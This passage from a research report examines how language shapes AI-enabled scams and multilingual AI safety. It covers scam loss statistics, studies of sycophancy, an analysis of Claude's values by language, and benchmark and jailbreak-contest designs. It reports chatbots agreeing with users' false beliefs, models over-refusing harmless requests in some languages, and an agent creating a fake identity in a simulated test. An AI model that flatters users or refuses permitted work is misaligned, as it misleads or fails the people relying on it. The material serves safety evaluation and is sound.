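Even the effect of fluent Estonian is hard to isolate, because the published totals don't separate scams by language. A few large cases also shift the totals in a country this small. One machinery manufacturer lost more than €1 million, over 3% of the year's total.

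The losses haven't tripled again. Tähismaa reports that Estonian police received 1,816 reports of phone and internet fraud in the first half of 2026, with losses of €13.2 million. Policing then seems to have reduced the fraud. According to Lenta.ru's *В Эстонии заметили одну деталь после закрытия кол-центров на Украине* (2026), Estonian reports of such fraud fell sharply after Ukrainian authorities closed 94 scam call centres. Lenta.ru is a Russian outlet and hardly neutral about Ukraine, though it cites the Estonian newspaper Postimees. If the report is right, the number of victims fell without any change in how well scammers could speak Estonian.

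### Other evidence from scam losses

Iceland had a similar surge earlier. Insurance Journal's *Hi, I hope you are not busy?* (2019) reports that translation apps became adequate in Icelandic around 2018. Landsbankinn, a large bank, said there were about six times as many online fraud cases in 2019 as the year before. But the government had lifted its limits on sending money abroad only months before the apps improved. Since better translation made Icelanders easier to deceive and lifting the limits made their money easier to take, we can't tell from the sixfold rise how much each change contributed.

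Arion Bank's *Anyone can fall for an online scam* also attributes the growth of fraud in Iceland to both changes. These changes can't easily explain all of the growth, because fraud was still rising years later. Arion Bank (2026) cites a central bank estimate of about 1 billion krónur in fraud for 2024, considerably more than in previous years.

Figures that divide one bank's customers by language are more useful, because those customers share the same payment system and police. The Baltic bank SEB published such figures for the first half of 2024, before fluent Estonian became common in scam calls. *Fraud in the Baltics* (The Baltic Times, 2024) reports that Estonian speakers made up 65% of the cases in Estonia and Russian speakers just over 30%, but each group bore about half of the losses. The average loss per case was therefore roughly twice as high for Russian speakers.

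SEB's security chief, Katlin Kukk, said scam callers mainly used Russian. That could explain why Lithuania, where fewer people speak it, had the lowest losses from phone fraud of the three countries. Scammers found other ways to reach Lithuanians, though. Investment fraud made up almost 40% of losses there, compared with less than 15% in Latvia.

These figures suggest that speaking a small language used to protect people from scams, while knowing a widely spoken one exposed them. They don't prove it, because SEB doesn't say how many of its customers speak each language, and Russian speakers in Estonia may differ from Estonian speakers in age, savings and the kinds of fraud they face. The pattern also didn't simply reverse after 2025. In ERR News' *Scammers stay one step ahead of state and businesses*, an official at Estonia's Ministry of Finance says that scammers are again often targeting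 older people and Russian speakers.

Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. Daily Baltic's *AI helps cybercriminals target victims more precisely* (2026) describes a survey of 22,200 people in 15 European countries, in which average losses were highest in Switzerland, Denmark and Belgium. Danish is a fairly small language, but Danes are also rich, which could also explain their high losses. Estonia's losses were small by European standards, even after its language barrier had fallen.

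Only 39% of the victims in that survey had told the police. Police figures could mislead if some language groups report less than others. For example, if 39% of one group's victims and 20% of another's went to the police, the first group would seem to suffer almost twice as much fraud even if the true rates were equal. Scientific American's *Cybercrime Security Gap Leaves People Who Aren’t Proficient in English Poorly Protected* reports that researchers found language is often a barrier for people in the United States dealing with cybercrime, which is a reason to expect such differences.

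Banks can also stop or recover the money after a scam has deceived someone, and this doesn't depend on anyone understanding the message. Finance Finland, an industry body, says criminals now use AI to write phishing messages in fluent Finnish. Phishing cases in its 2025 figures involved €53.1 million and almost 17,000 people. Banks blocked or recovered €31.2 million, or 59%, and saved the funds of 13,000 people, or 76%. If banks did as well for the invented language in the table, about 7 of its 28.5 victims would lose money, roughly the same number as if its filters were as good as those for English.

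None of these figures isolates the effect of language. A bank like SEB could nearly do so by comparing losses among its Estonian-speaking and Russian-speaking customers before and after 2025. Changes in payment rules or policing would affect both groups, so they probably couldn't explain a much larger rise among Estonian speakers. But the closure of a call centre that operated in only one of the languages could still skew the comparison, as could the difference between the two groups' savings.

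### Chatbots that agree too readily

In the user case, a chatbot can harm people without complying with an obviously harmful request, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear even if it isn't true.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. The prompts covered 33 topics, from technology to drug use. The models didn't write answers. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one answer that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which the model found more probable:

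score = (log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token N)) ÷ N

P is the probability the model gives each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by the number of tokens, N, keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because of their length. If the agreeing answer scores −1.2 and the other −1.5, the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt. The table shows how often this happened.

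| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 languages with less data | 5 languages with least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The middle group includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and the last includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Every model was most sycophantic in the last group. But Gemma and Sarvam-M, which their developers had adapted to some middle-group languages, did about as well in that group as in high-resource languages. Sarvam-M did far worse in the last group, so good results in Hindi are weak evidence of how a model will do in Khmer.

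The models showed no extra protection on safety-critical topics. Between the first and last groups, Mistral's rate rose by 29 points on both neutral and safety-critical topics, while Sarvam-M's rose by 35 points on neutral topics and 41 on safety-critical ones. Several models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

The method makes these rates hard to interpret. A model that couldn't tell the two answers apart would prefer the agreeing one about half the time, and many of the rates in the last column are close to 50%. So part of the rise may reflect weak ability in the language rather than a stronger tendency to agree. Weak ability can't easily explain rates above 70%, although agreeing answers might also score well because they use more predictable phrases. The test also doesn't show what the models would have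 written on their own.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, distinguished sycophancy from ignorance. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six well-resourced languages, then pressed them to reconsider, for example by saying that most people disagreed. A model that gives up a correct answer is sycophantic in the strict sense, while one that changes a wrong answer may not have known the right one.

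Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English but also most sycophantic. On one set of questions, it abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English and only 10% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini varied less, abandoning 16% to 26% depending on the language. Less training data therefore doesn't always mean more sycophancy, at least among major languages.

Among commercial models, agreement varied less predictably with language. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three older models on 353 opinions about subjects such as abortion and climate change. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of them in Arabic and 18% in English. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 36% in Arabic, 11% in English and 2% in Portuguese. But the prompts presented each opinion as a friend's and asked for the model's view, so agreement wasn't necessarily sycophancy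 toward the user.

A chatbot's ignorance and its sycophancy can be equally dangerous to someone seeking advice. If the mother in Mombasa says she thinks the market product is safe for her child, a chatbot might agree because it doesn't know better or because she sounded confident. More knowledge of Kiswahili and local products would help with the chatbot's ignorance but might not make it any less sycophantic.

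### How Claude's values vary by language

*Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, draws on real conversations instead of test prompts. Researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on their work. The sample covered three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. A Claude model noted which of 339 values, such as accuracy or encouragement, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then found which values tended to occur together and combined them into four scales.

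Claude's responses still differed by language after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to affirm people's ideas and work. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. On another scale, it was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

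The concern about bad advice is that an Arabic speaker who describes a dubious investment might get more encouragement and fewer warnings than an English speaker. The study doesn't show that this happens. It measured the values Claude expressed, not whether its advice was right or what people did next, and a warm answer can still contain a clear warning. The scale from deference to caution, which matters most for safety, was one of the two that varied least between languages.

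The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder, an AI news site, also points out that the model that labelled the conversations is from the same family as the models studied, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out language bias in the labels. Some of the difference may be desirable, since people expect different manners in different languages.

Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data. If so, the differences could be larger in low-resource languages, but a sample of the 20 most common languages can't show this.

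Chatbots that tend to agree with users could also make scams more dangerous. The retired teacher near Durban might paste the pension message into a chatbot and say she thinks it's real, and it might agree. None of these four studies tested that situation, so the percentages here are invented for illustration. If 40% of the people a scam would otherwise deceive asked a chatbot first, and it talked 80% of them out of responding, the 28.5 victims in the table would fall to about 19. If it agreed with users more often in isiZulu and stopped only 40% of those who asked, there would be about 24 victims.

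## Evaluations that would measure the gap

No published evaluation seems to test, in both English and a low-resource language, whether a chatbot refuses to help with scams and whether the recipient's filter blocks those same scams. Most cover only the chatbot. The closest to a test of both is a joint government test of AI agents in nine languages. About half of its tasks involve fraud, but it doesn't measure whether a scam message would reach or fool anyone. Researchers could test both stages with existing methods if they avoided some common mistakes.

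### Where a multilingual test can go wrong

Researchers choose the languages, produce the prompts, collect a model's answers, judge them and report the results. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a difference in safety between languages.

The choice of languages often depends on who can check the answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the government test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which the participating institutes chose ten languages that their own experts knew well, including Kiswahili and Telugu. People checked the answers in every language, but the test left out isiZulu and Hausa.

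Translation can change what a prompt tests. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT translated material for SafetyBench, a Chinese and English benchmark, it refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. Even an accurate translation may not suit the place where the test is run. Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers in the joint test by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T.S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about copying his work no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law.

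Agents can use software tools as well as write, so testing them in another language can require translating the tools too. For *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had to translate about 1,000 tools in addition to the tasks. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which could make the tool fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's safeguards.

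Small samples make it hard to tell a real difference from chance. Seah and colleagues gave each agent 156 tasks per language and ran each task once. With that many tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so two languages could easily differ by several points by chance.

Judging is probably the least reliable step. In the test by Vij and colleagues, a language model judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the automated judge accepted because of the warning. The two judges in the agent test did worse. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

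A judge that is too lenient in one language can make a model seem safer in that language when it isn't. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Telugu. If the judge misses 10% of the harmful English answers and 40% of the harmful Telugu ones, the measured rates are 18% in English and 12% in Telugu.

Finally, an average across languages can hide poor performance in one of them. Mustafa and Wu cite a Singaporean test in which the classifier WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.79 in Singlish and 0.02 in Tamil, which average to about 0.41.

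### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Researchers who want to test whether a chatbot will write a fake pension notice in isiZulu could get a prompt in three ways. They could translate an English prompt about the US Social Security Administration, which few isiZulu speakers deal with. They could replace the American agency in that prompt with a South African one. Or they could ask an isiZulu speaker to write a prompt based on a scam that people around her have received. The last method is the most likely to cover scams that have no English equivalent.

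For LinguaSafe, a 2025 benchmark, Ning and colleagues combined machine translation with rewriting by a language model and corrections by people. Mustafa and Wu report that the rewriting and corrections cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. Not every error changes the request in a prompt, but a starting rate of 71% is a strong reason to distrust studies that use unchecked machine translation.

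LinguaSafe also tests for over-refusal. Claude gave fewer unsafe responses in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it was also more likely to treat harmless requests in those languages as dangerous. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed the second result. LinguaSafe's categories of harm are still largely Western, though, and better translation can't add local scams that were never included.

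*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The prompts average 8.7 tokens and imitate short questions that someone might type into a chatbot. They cover 11 subjects, including self-harm (395 prompts), health (354) and radicalisation (227). A project manager checked that each prompt fitted its category, and the team removed duplicates and ambiguous entries.

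The prompts are all in Standard Albanian, though, so they don't systematically cover slang or the two main dialects, Gheg and Tosk. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a model look safer than it is. The dataset also has no fraud category, and the closest is a group of 202 prompts about regulated goods and illegal acts.

A native dataset alone can't measure a gap between languages. If a model fails on 20% of the Albanian prompts and 10% of an unrelated English set, the Albanian prompts may be harder. Zaghouani and colleagues supply an English version of every prompt, but they produced it with Google Translate and didn't systematically correct it. A fair comparison would require fixing those translations first.

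The examples Mustafa and Wu give only partly support their claim that native benchmarks consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss. ChatGPT failed on 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a benchmark built around Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other sets. But all three are in Chinese, and the FLAMES prompts are more adversarial, so the difference may have little to do with translation. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, provides better evidence that the style of language matters. Models that seemed safe when prompted in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese.

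Native writing also takes more work and brings its own biases. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), another African benchmark, used queries from 155 experts in healthcare and other sensitive fields. For AraSafe, 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries wrote prompts, but about two-thirds of them came from Egypt.

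### What 37 benchmarks cover

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and 10 test general ability. They scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine features, where 0 means the benchmark largely omits the feature and 2 means it addresses the feature systematically. The table gives the averages for the safety benchmarks.

| Feature | Average score out of 2 |
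|---|---|
| Separate results for each language | 1.44 |
| Attention to the shortage of data | 1.33 |
| Data from native speakers | 1.07 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.96 |
| Measurement of over-refusal | 0.93 |
| Local categories of harm | 0.81 |
| Community involvement | 0.78 |
| Testing suited to real services | 0.78 |
| Dialects and mixed languages | 0.44 |

Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks. Researchers evidently know how to collect test data in these languages but have rarely done so for safety. Only 5 safety benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically, and 18 make no real allowance for dialects or for people who mix languages.

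One of the five, CSRT, tested a type of defence that blocks text that a model scores as unusual, on the theory that attacks tend to look unusual. The defence blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali requests and 97.9% of harmless requests that mixed languages.

The scores are good enough to show broad patterns but not to rank similar benchmarks. When the second author independently scored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors gave the same score only 51% of the time, though 92% of their scores were within one point of each other. They agreed least about native data, dialects and suitability for real services, and then tightened the definitions. Some scores are still puzzling. MultiJail, for example, gets 1 for native data, although its makers translated its prompts from English and the scoring guide gives 0 for mostly translated data.

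The review recommends that benchmark developers include some native prompts, report each language separately, use local categories of harm, measure false positives, cover dialects and mixed languages, and test under realistic conditions. These suggestions are sensible, but Mustafa and Wu acknowledge that nobody has shown to what extent better benchmarks lead to better protection. None of the review's nine features concerns the person who receives a message.

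### The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark

In spring 2026, the mobile industry body GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi held a contest to find prompts that make models misbehave in African languages. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts. The benchmark, released on 29 July, includes 4,216 of them, about one in ten.

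| Language | Share of tests | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 33.4% | 1,408 |
| Hausa | 21.6% | 911 |
| Yoruba | 14.1% | 594 |
| Igbo | 9.3% | 392 |
| Zulu | 6.4% | 270 |
| Afrikaans | 3.7% | 156 |
| Amharic | 3.3% | 139 |
| Akan | 3.2% | 135 |

The benchmark covers 18 languages, so the other ten share the remaining 5%, or about 20 tests each at most. The shares probably depend heavily on who entered the contest, and they don't show where models are weakest.

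Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) explains how the organisers selected the tests. They discarded incomplete entries and removed near-duplicates with software that compares meaning across languages. Two language models, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, then scored each attempt on a 20-point scale, and Claude Sonnet settled disagreements. Finally, the organisers reran the prompts and kept only those that reliably produced harmful behaviour.

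Rerunning the prompts helps by removing failures that happened once by chance. But Zindi doesn't say in its account whether native speakers checked the automated verdicts, and automated judges were especially unreliable in Kiswahili in the joint agent test.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Zindi assigned participants an open model for each language, such as a 2-billion-parameter model for Swahili and a 0.4-billion-parameter model for Zulu and Afrikaans. A prompt that works on these may fail on the much larger chatbots that most people use. The organisers also kept only successful attacks, so the assigned models fail nearly every test by design and the benchmark can't provide a failure rate for them.

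The exact share of the benchmark that concerns fraud is unclear. GSMA mentions "financial risk" but doesn't include it in its list of the eight largest of the 16 risk categories. The smallest category listed has 6.1% of the tests, so financial risk should have at most 6.1%, or about 257 tests. Some fraud could also come under illegal activity (13.0%) or harmful instructions (14.5%).

tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out that the published material contains no scores for any model. The contest rules did require an English version of every prompt, however. A developer could therefore run both versions on a commercial chatbot and compare the results, after checking the translations.

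### What developers and governments have agreed to do

AI companies have promised more multilingual testing, but their promises don't mention scams, and the companies can choose which languages to test. The main promises are the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms among the companies involved.

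ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) describes two voluntary pledges by AI companies. They promise to publish statistics about how people use AI and to evaluate "multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages" with tools and benchmarks of their choice. They also promise to work with local organisations on tests for underrepresented languages.

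According to ThePrint, only the usage statistics have a deadline, which is the next AI summit. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* says the summit will be in Geneva in 2027. The wording about capabilities is also loose enough that a company could arguably keep its promise by showing that its model answers exam questions well in Hindi, without testing whether the model refuses to help with fraud in Hausa.

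In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, while Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute says the official outcome left out many of the risks discussed at the summit. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) want independent researchers to run tests and companies to publish detailed results from their own tests.

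Anthropic published its study of Claude's values in 20 languages five months after the summit, but that study didn't test safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, published more specific advice on 7 July 2026 in a brief on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The brief recommends thorough testing in a few high-priority languages, basic testing in others, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can use any language.

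Much of the advice would also suit scam evaluations. The brief recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, since a failure could come from the model or the classifier around it. It also recommends checking automated judges in each language before relying on them, and reporting disagreement between raters. But the brief describes emerging practices and doesn't commit any company to follow them.

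For CBRN and cyber risks, the Forum wants to measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The same measurement matters for scams, since a scammer may already have a good translator.

Governments have published more results than these initiatives. In the second joint test, Vij and colleagues ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on 699 prompts, though some languages had only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. On average across languages, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 points of English. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

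The third test, by Seah and colleagues, is more relevant because fraud was one of its two subjects. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of all tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%. Pass rates were higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model.

These pass rates reflect both safety and ability, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The tools were simulated, which kept the test from harming anyone, but agents could sometimes tell. In one case, an agent created a fake identity while remarking that people should use such simulations responsibly.

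Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two more government projects. In a contest, people from 14 countries tested AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages, and found inadequate multilingual protections. A joint evaluation with South Korea tested whether agents leak data during routine work. Neither project seems to test scams on the people who would receive them.

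### A paired test of the same scams

A test of the whole path could use 400 scams, each in English, Kiswahili and isiZulu. Real reports in each language would supply about a third of the scams, and bilingual speakers would adapt each one to the other two languages, so the originals would not all be in one language. The set should include messages with and without links, and both formal notices and personal requests.

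Each scam needs three prompts in every language:

- A request that states the fraudulent purpose, to measure refusals and the recall of a guardrail classifier.
- A harmless request on the same subject, such as how to report the scam, to measure over-refusal and the classifier's false positives.
- A request for the message alone, with no mention of fraud, to produce text for native speakers to rate and recipient filters to check.

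Without the third prompt, a chatbot that refuses openly fraudulent requests would produce nothing to rate. And if it refused more often in English than in isiZulu, the ratings for the two languages would cover different scams.

Native speakers would judge the answers in the original language. They would rate the messages mixed in with genuine ones from banks, churches and relatives, without knowing which came from a model. They should score grammar, register and local details separately, since a scammer may find it easier to correct a wrong agency name than an unnatural tone.

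The filter test would send the same messages to accounts that the researchers control, or run them through a copy of the filter if the provider agrees. The provider's cooperation would give better results, because new test accounts lack the history that a real filter may use. The sender and link should be the same in every language, and the messages should be in random order in case the filter learns from earlier ones. The researchers would also need genuine messages to count how many the filter blocks by mistake.

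Researchers could check whether AI-written scam texts are realistic by comparing them with real ones. *MOZ-Smishing* (Ali, Saide and colleagues, 2025) collects real texts from mobile-money scams in Mozambique. Those texts are in Portuguese, so researchers would still have to collect examples in most of the country's other languages.

The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

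| Measure | English | Kiswahili | isiZulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests refused | 90% | 82% | 65% |
| Fraudulent requests flagged by the classifier | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Harmless requests flagged by the classifier | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| Messages rated 4 or 5 out of 5 by native speakers | 96% | 81% | 38% |
| Scams with a known bad link caught by the filter | 97% | 96% | 95% |
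| Scams without a link caught by the filter | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| Genuine messages blocked by the filter | 1% | 2% | 4% |

In this example, Kiswahili speakers may receive more convincing scams than isiZulu speakers because the model writes isiZulu badly. Measuring only refusals would wrongly suggest that isiZulu speakers face the greatest danger. Both groups would benefit from better detection of scam messages without links, but hardly at all from better detection of bad links. The chatbot also refuses 12% of the harmless requests that isiZulu speakers make.

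Using the same scams in each language also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the model refuses 360 of the 400 fraudulent requests in English and 328 in Kiswahili. It refuses 40 only in English (*b*) and 8 only in Kiswahili (*c*). With *n* scams, the gap and its standard error are:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n = (40 − 8) ÷ 400 = 8 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = 1.7 percentage points

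The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 3.3 points either way. With 400 unrelated scams in each language, it would be 4.8 points. Marx and Dunaiski kept 47 prompts for their single-message test. With that many paired scams, the margin would be nearly 10 points, too wide to detect an 8-point gap.

The human ratings needn't be expensive. If three people each spent two minutes on each of 400 messages, the work would take 40 hours per language. Professionals who adapted text for RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark, earned $19 to $54 an hour. At those rates, rating one model's messages would cost about $760 to $2,160 per language. Judging the answers, writing the prompts and getting access to real filters would add to the cost.

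### Limits on testing people

This test doesn't require researchers to send scams to people who haven't agreed to take part, so it wouldn't measure the last number in the chain, how many recipients believe the message. Volunteers could sort real messages from fake ones, but people look more carefully when they know that some messages are scams. Their results would probably underestimate how many people a real scam would fool.

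A simulated phishing campaign produces more realistic results but deceives people. An ethics committee should approve it. Researchers should record only clicks, never passwords or payments, and explain the test to participants afterwards. The phishing studies in Germany and Melanesia used safeguards such as a warning beforehand or a link straight to an explanation.

Those studies took place at work, where an IT department could help. Researchers would find it much harder to justify testing fake pension notices on retired people at home, who may panic about their income or stop trusting genuine notices. Recently resettled refugees may feel unable to refuse a request from an organisation that helps them. A fake message from a church can damage trust between people who know each other.

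Small language communities need extra protection because naming a village, church or employer could identify participants even without their names. Publishing the most effective messages would also give scammers tested text in a language where good scam writing may still be scarce. Researchers could publish the rates and methods but share the messages only with filter developers and other vetted teams. They should also remove phone numbers and names from real scam reports and let raters stop if the material distresses them.

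## Training data and methods that could narrow the gap

Safety training in more languages can greatly reduce harmful answers, even in languages with little training text. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The training often makes these models worse at mathematics or more likely to refuse harmless requests. These methods mainly help people who use chatbots in their own language. People who receive scams would probably gain more from a shared collection of local scam messages for training filters.

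### More text, and safety teaching during pre-training

Extra multilingual pre-training made little difference when Shen and colleagues tested it with Llama 2, although a model trained on more isiZulu text should learn more from safety examples in isiZulu. Adding a language to an existing model can weaken its safeguards, even when the training data is harmless. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which this happened after fine-tuning on new or invented languages. A developer who adds Hausa to a model should therefore retest its safeguards.

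Lucas and colleagues propose teaching safety during pre-training as well. The model would see examples of what counts as abuse in a particular place and what counts as legitimate discussion. These examples could take up far less space than the general text, and developers could start with about 20 widely used languages. Lucas and colleagues say this approach reduces harm by 78–89%.

That figure comes from Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, who added the safety examples after pre-training. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 101 languages, to follow instructions. To produce the safety examples, they gave an early version of their model harmful prompts with an instruction to behave safely, and it wrote refusals. They then trained the final model on the same prompts and refusals without the instruction, so that it would learn to refuse without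 being told to. These examples had a weight of 3% in the fine-tuning data.

People judged the results only in English, Arabic and Hindi, none of which is low-resource. In those languages, the share of harmful answers fell from 89–90% to 4–11%, a relative reduction of about 88–96%. The published range starts lower, at 78%, which appears to be the percentage-point drop in Hindi, from 89% to 11%. Only GPT-4 judged the results in languages with less text. In its ratings, harmful answers fell from 65% in isiZulu and 71% in Scottish Gaelic to 10% or less.

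These are large improvements, but the original model had no safety training, and the 120 test prompts in each language came from one of the collections used for training. The safety examples also lowered scores on general tests by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Üstün and colleagues found only one arguably false refusal when they read the model's answers to ordinary English and Turkish prompts. Few of those prompts would have sounded dangerous, though, so this is weak evidence about how often the model refuses harmless requests.

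Lucas and colleagues' main example of success undercuts their argument that training after pre-training can't do much in low-resource languages, because the example is itself training after pre-training. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that later safety training works once a model has seen enough of the language. That could explain why Shen and colleagues had so little success with Llama 2, which had probably seen far less text in those languages than mT5.

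Lucas and colleagues also tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 English dialects. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples cut the gap to 0.2 points or less, though the classifiers still missed more harmful text in six dialects. Lucas and colleagues attribute this remaining difference to pre-training, and they may well be right.

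### Safety training on translated data

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a set of such pairs in 12 European languages. Training on English pairs alone didn't make models reliably safe in the other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Training on several languages improved safety without lowering scores on Global MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

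*How I Aligned Your Model* presents a much larger dataset, MSafeTemp, with more than a million prompts in 44 languages. The dataset began as 2,500 English prompts, which were turned into templates with blanks in place of the harmful phrases. A model translated the templates, and the blanks were then filled with harmful, harmless or local terms. Many harmful prompts have a harmless counterpart with similar wording, so a developer can train a model to refuse the harmful one and answer the harmless one.

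The team first fine-tuned four chat models on refusals and helpful answers, then applied DPO. The table shows results before and after both stages on test prompts in up to 60 languages, except for the mathematics test.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
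| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |

All four models became safer, and the gains were nearly as large in languages left out of the training. But Olmo refused seven times as many harmless requests as before, while both Apertus models refused fewer. Llama barely changed on this measure, though its rate on a separate over-refusal test rose from 4.6% to 24.8%.

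Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. Human raters agreed with 91% of the dataset's "harmful" labels but only 65% of its "harmless" labels, because some prompts labeled harmless still sounded harmful. The team suspects that the general instruction data in the training mix caused part of the loss in mathematics, so that loss may be avoidable.

Filtering training data can matter as much as adding more of it. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work on Hindi by Paul and colleagues, in which 40,000 carefully filtered translations matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also describe an attempt to train open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, in which ambiguous refusals raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points until the researchers filtered them out.

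### Training a model to treat languages alike

Instead of relying on translated pairs to teach safety from scratch, a developer can use the model's own behaviour in English as a guide. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

gap = log P(safe answer) ÷ safe length − log P(unsafe answer) ÷ unsafe length

P is the probability the model gives the whole answer, and length is the number of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili, so the model hardly preferred safe answers in Swahili. Training then tries to minimise this quantity, averaged over the examples:

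loss = (β × gap in the other language − original gap in English)² + (size of the change in the English activation)²

The first part pulls the other language's gap towards the English one, and β is a setting that scales it. The second part keeps the model from changing much in English. If β is 1 and an example has the average gaps, the first part starts at (0.05 − 1.58)² = 2.34 in Swahili and falls to 0.34 if training raises the Swahili gap to 1.

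The researchers used Google Translate to translate 100 English preference pairs into six other languages, then trained models on all 700 pairs. The table gives the attack success rate on MultiJail. Any response other than a meaningful refusal counts as a successful attack, even if the answer is irrelevant.

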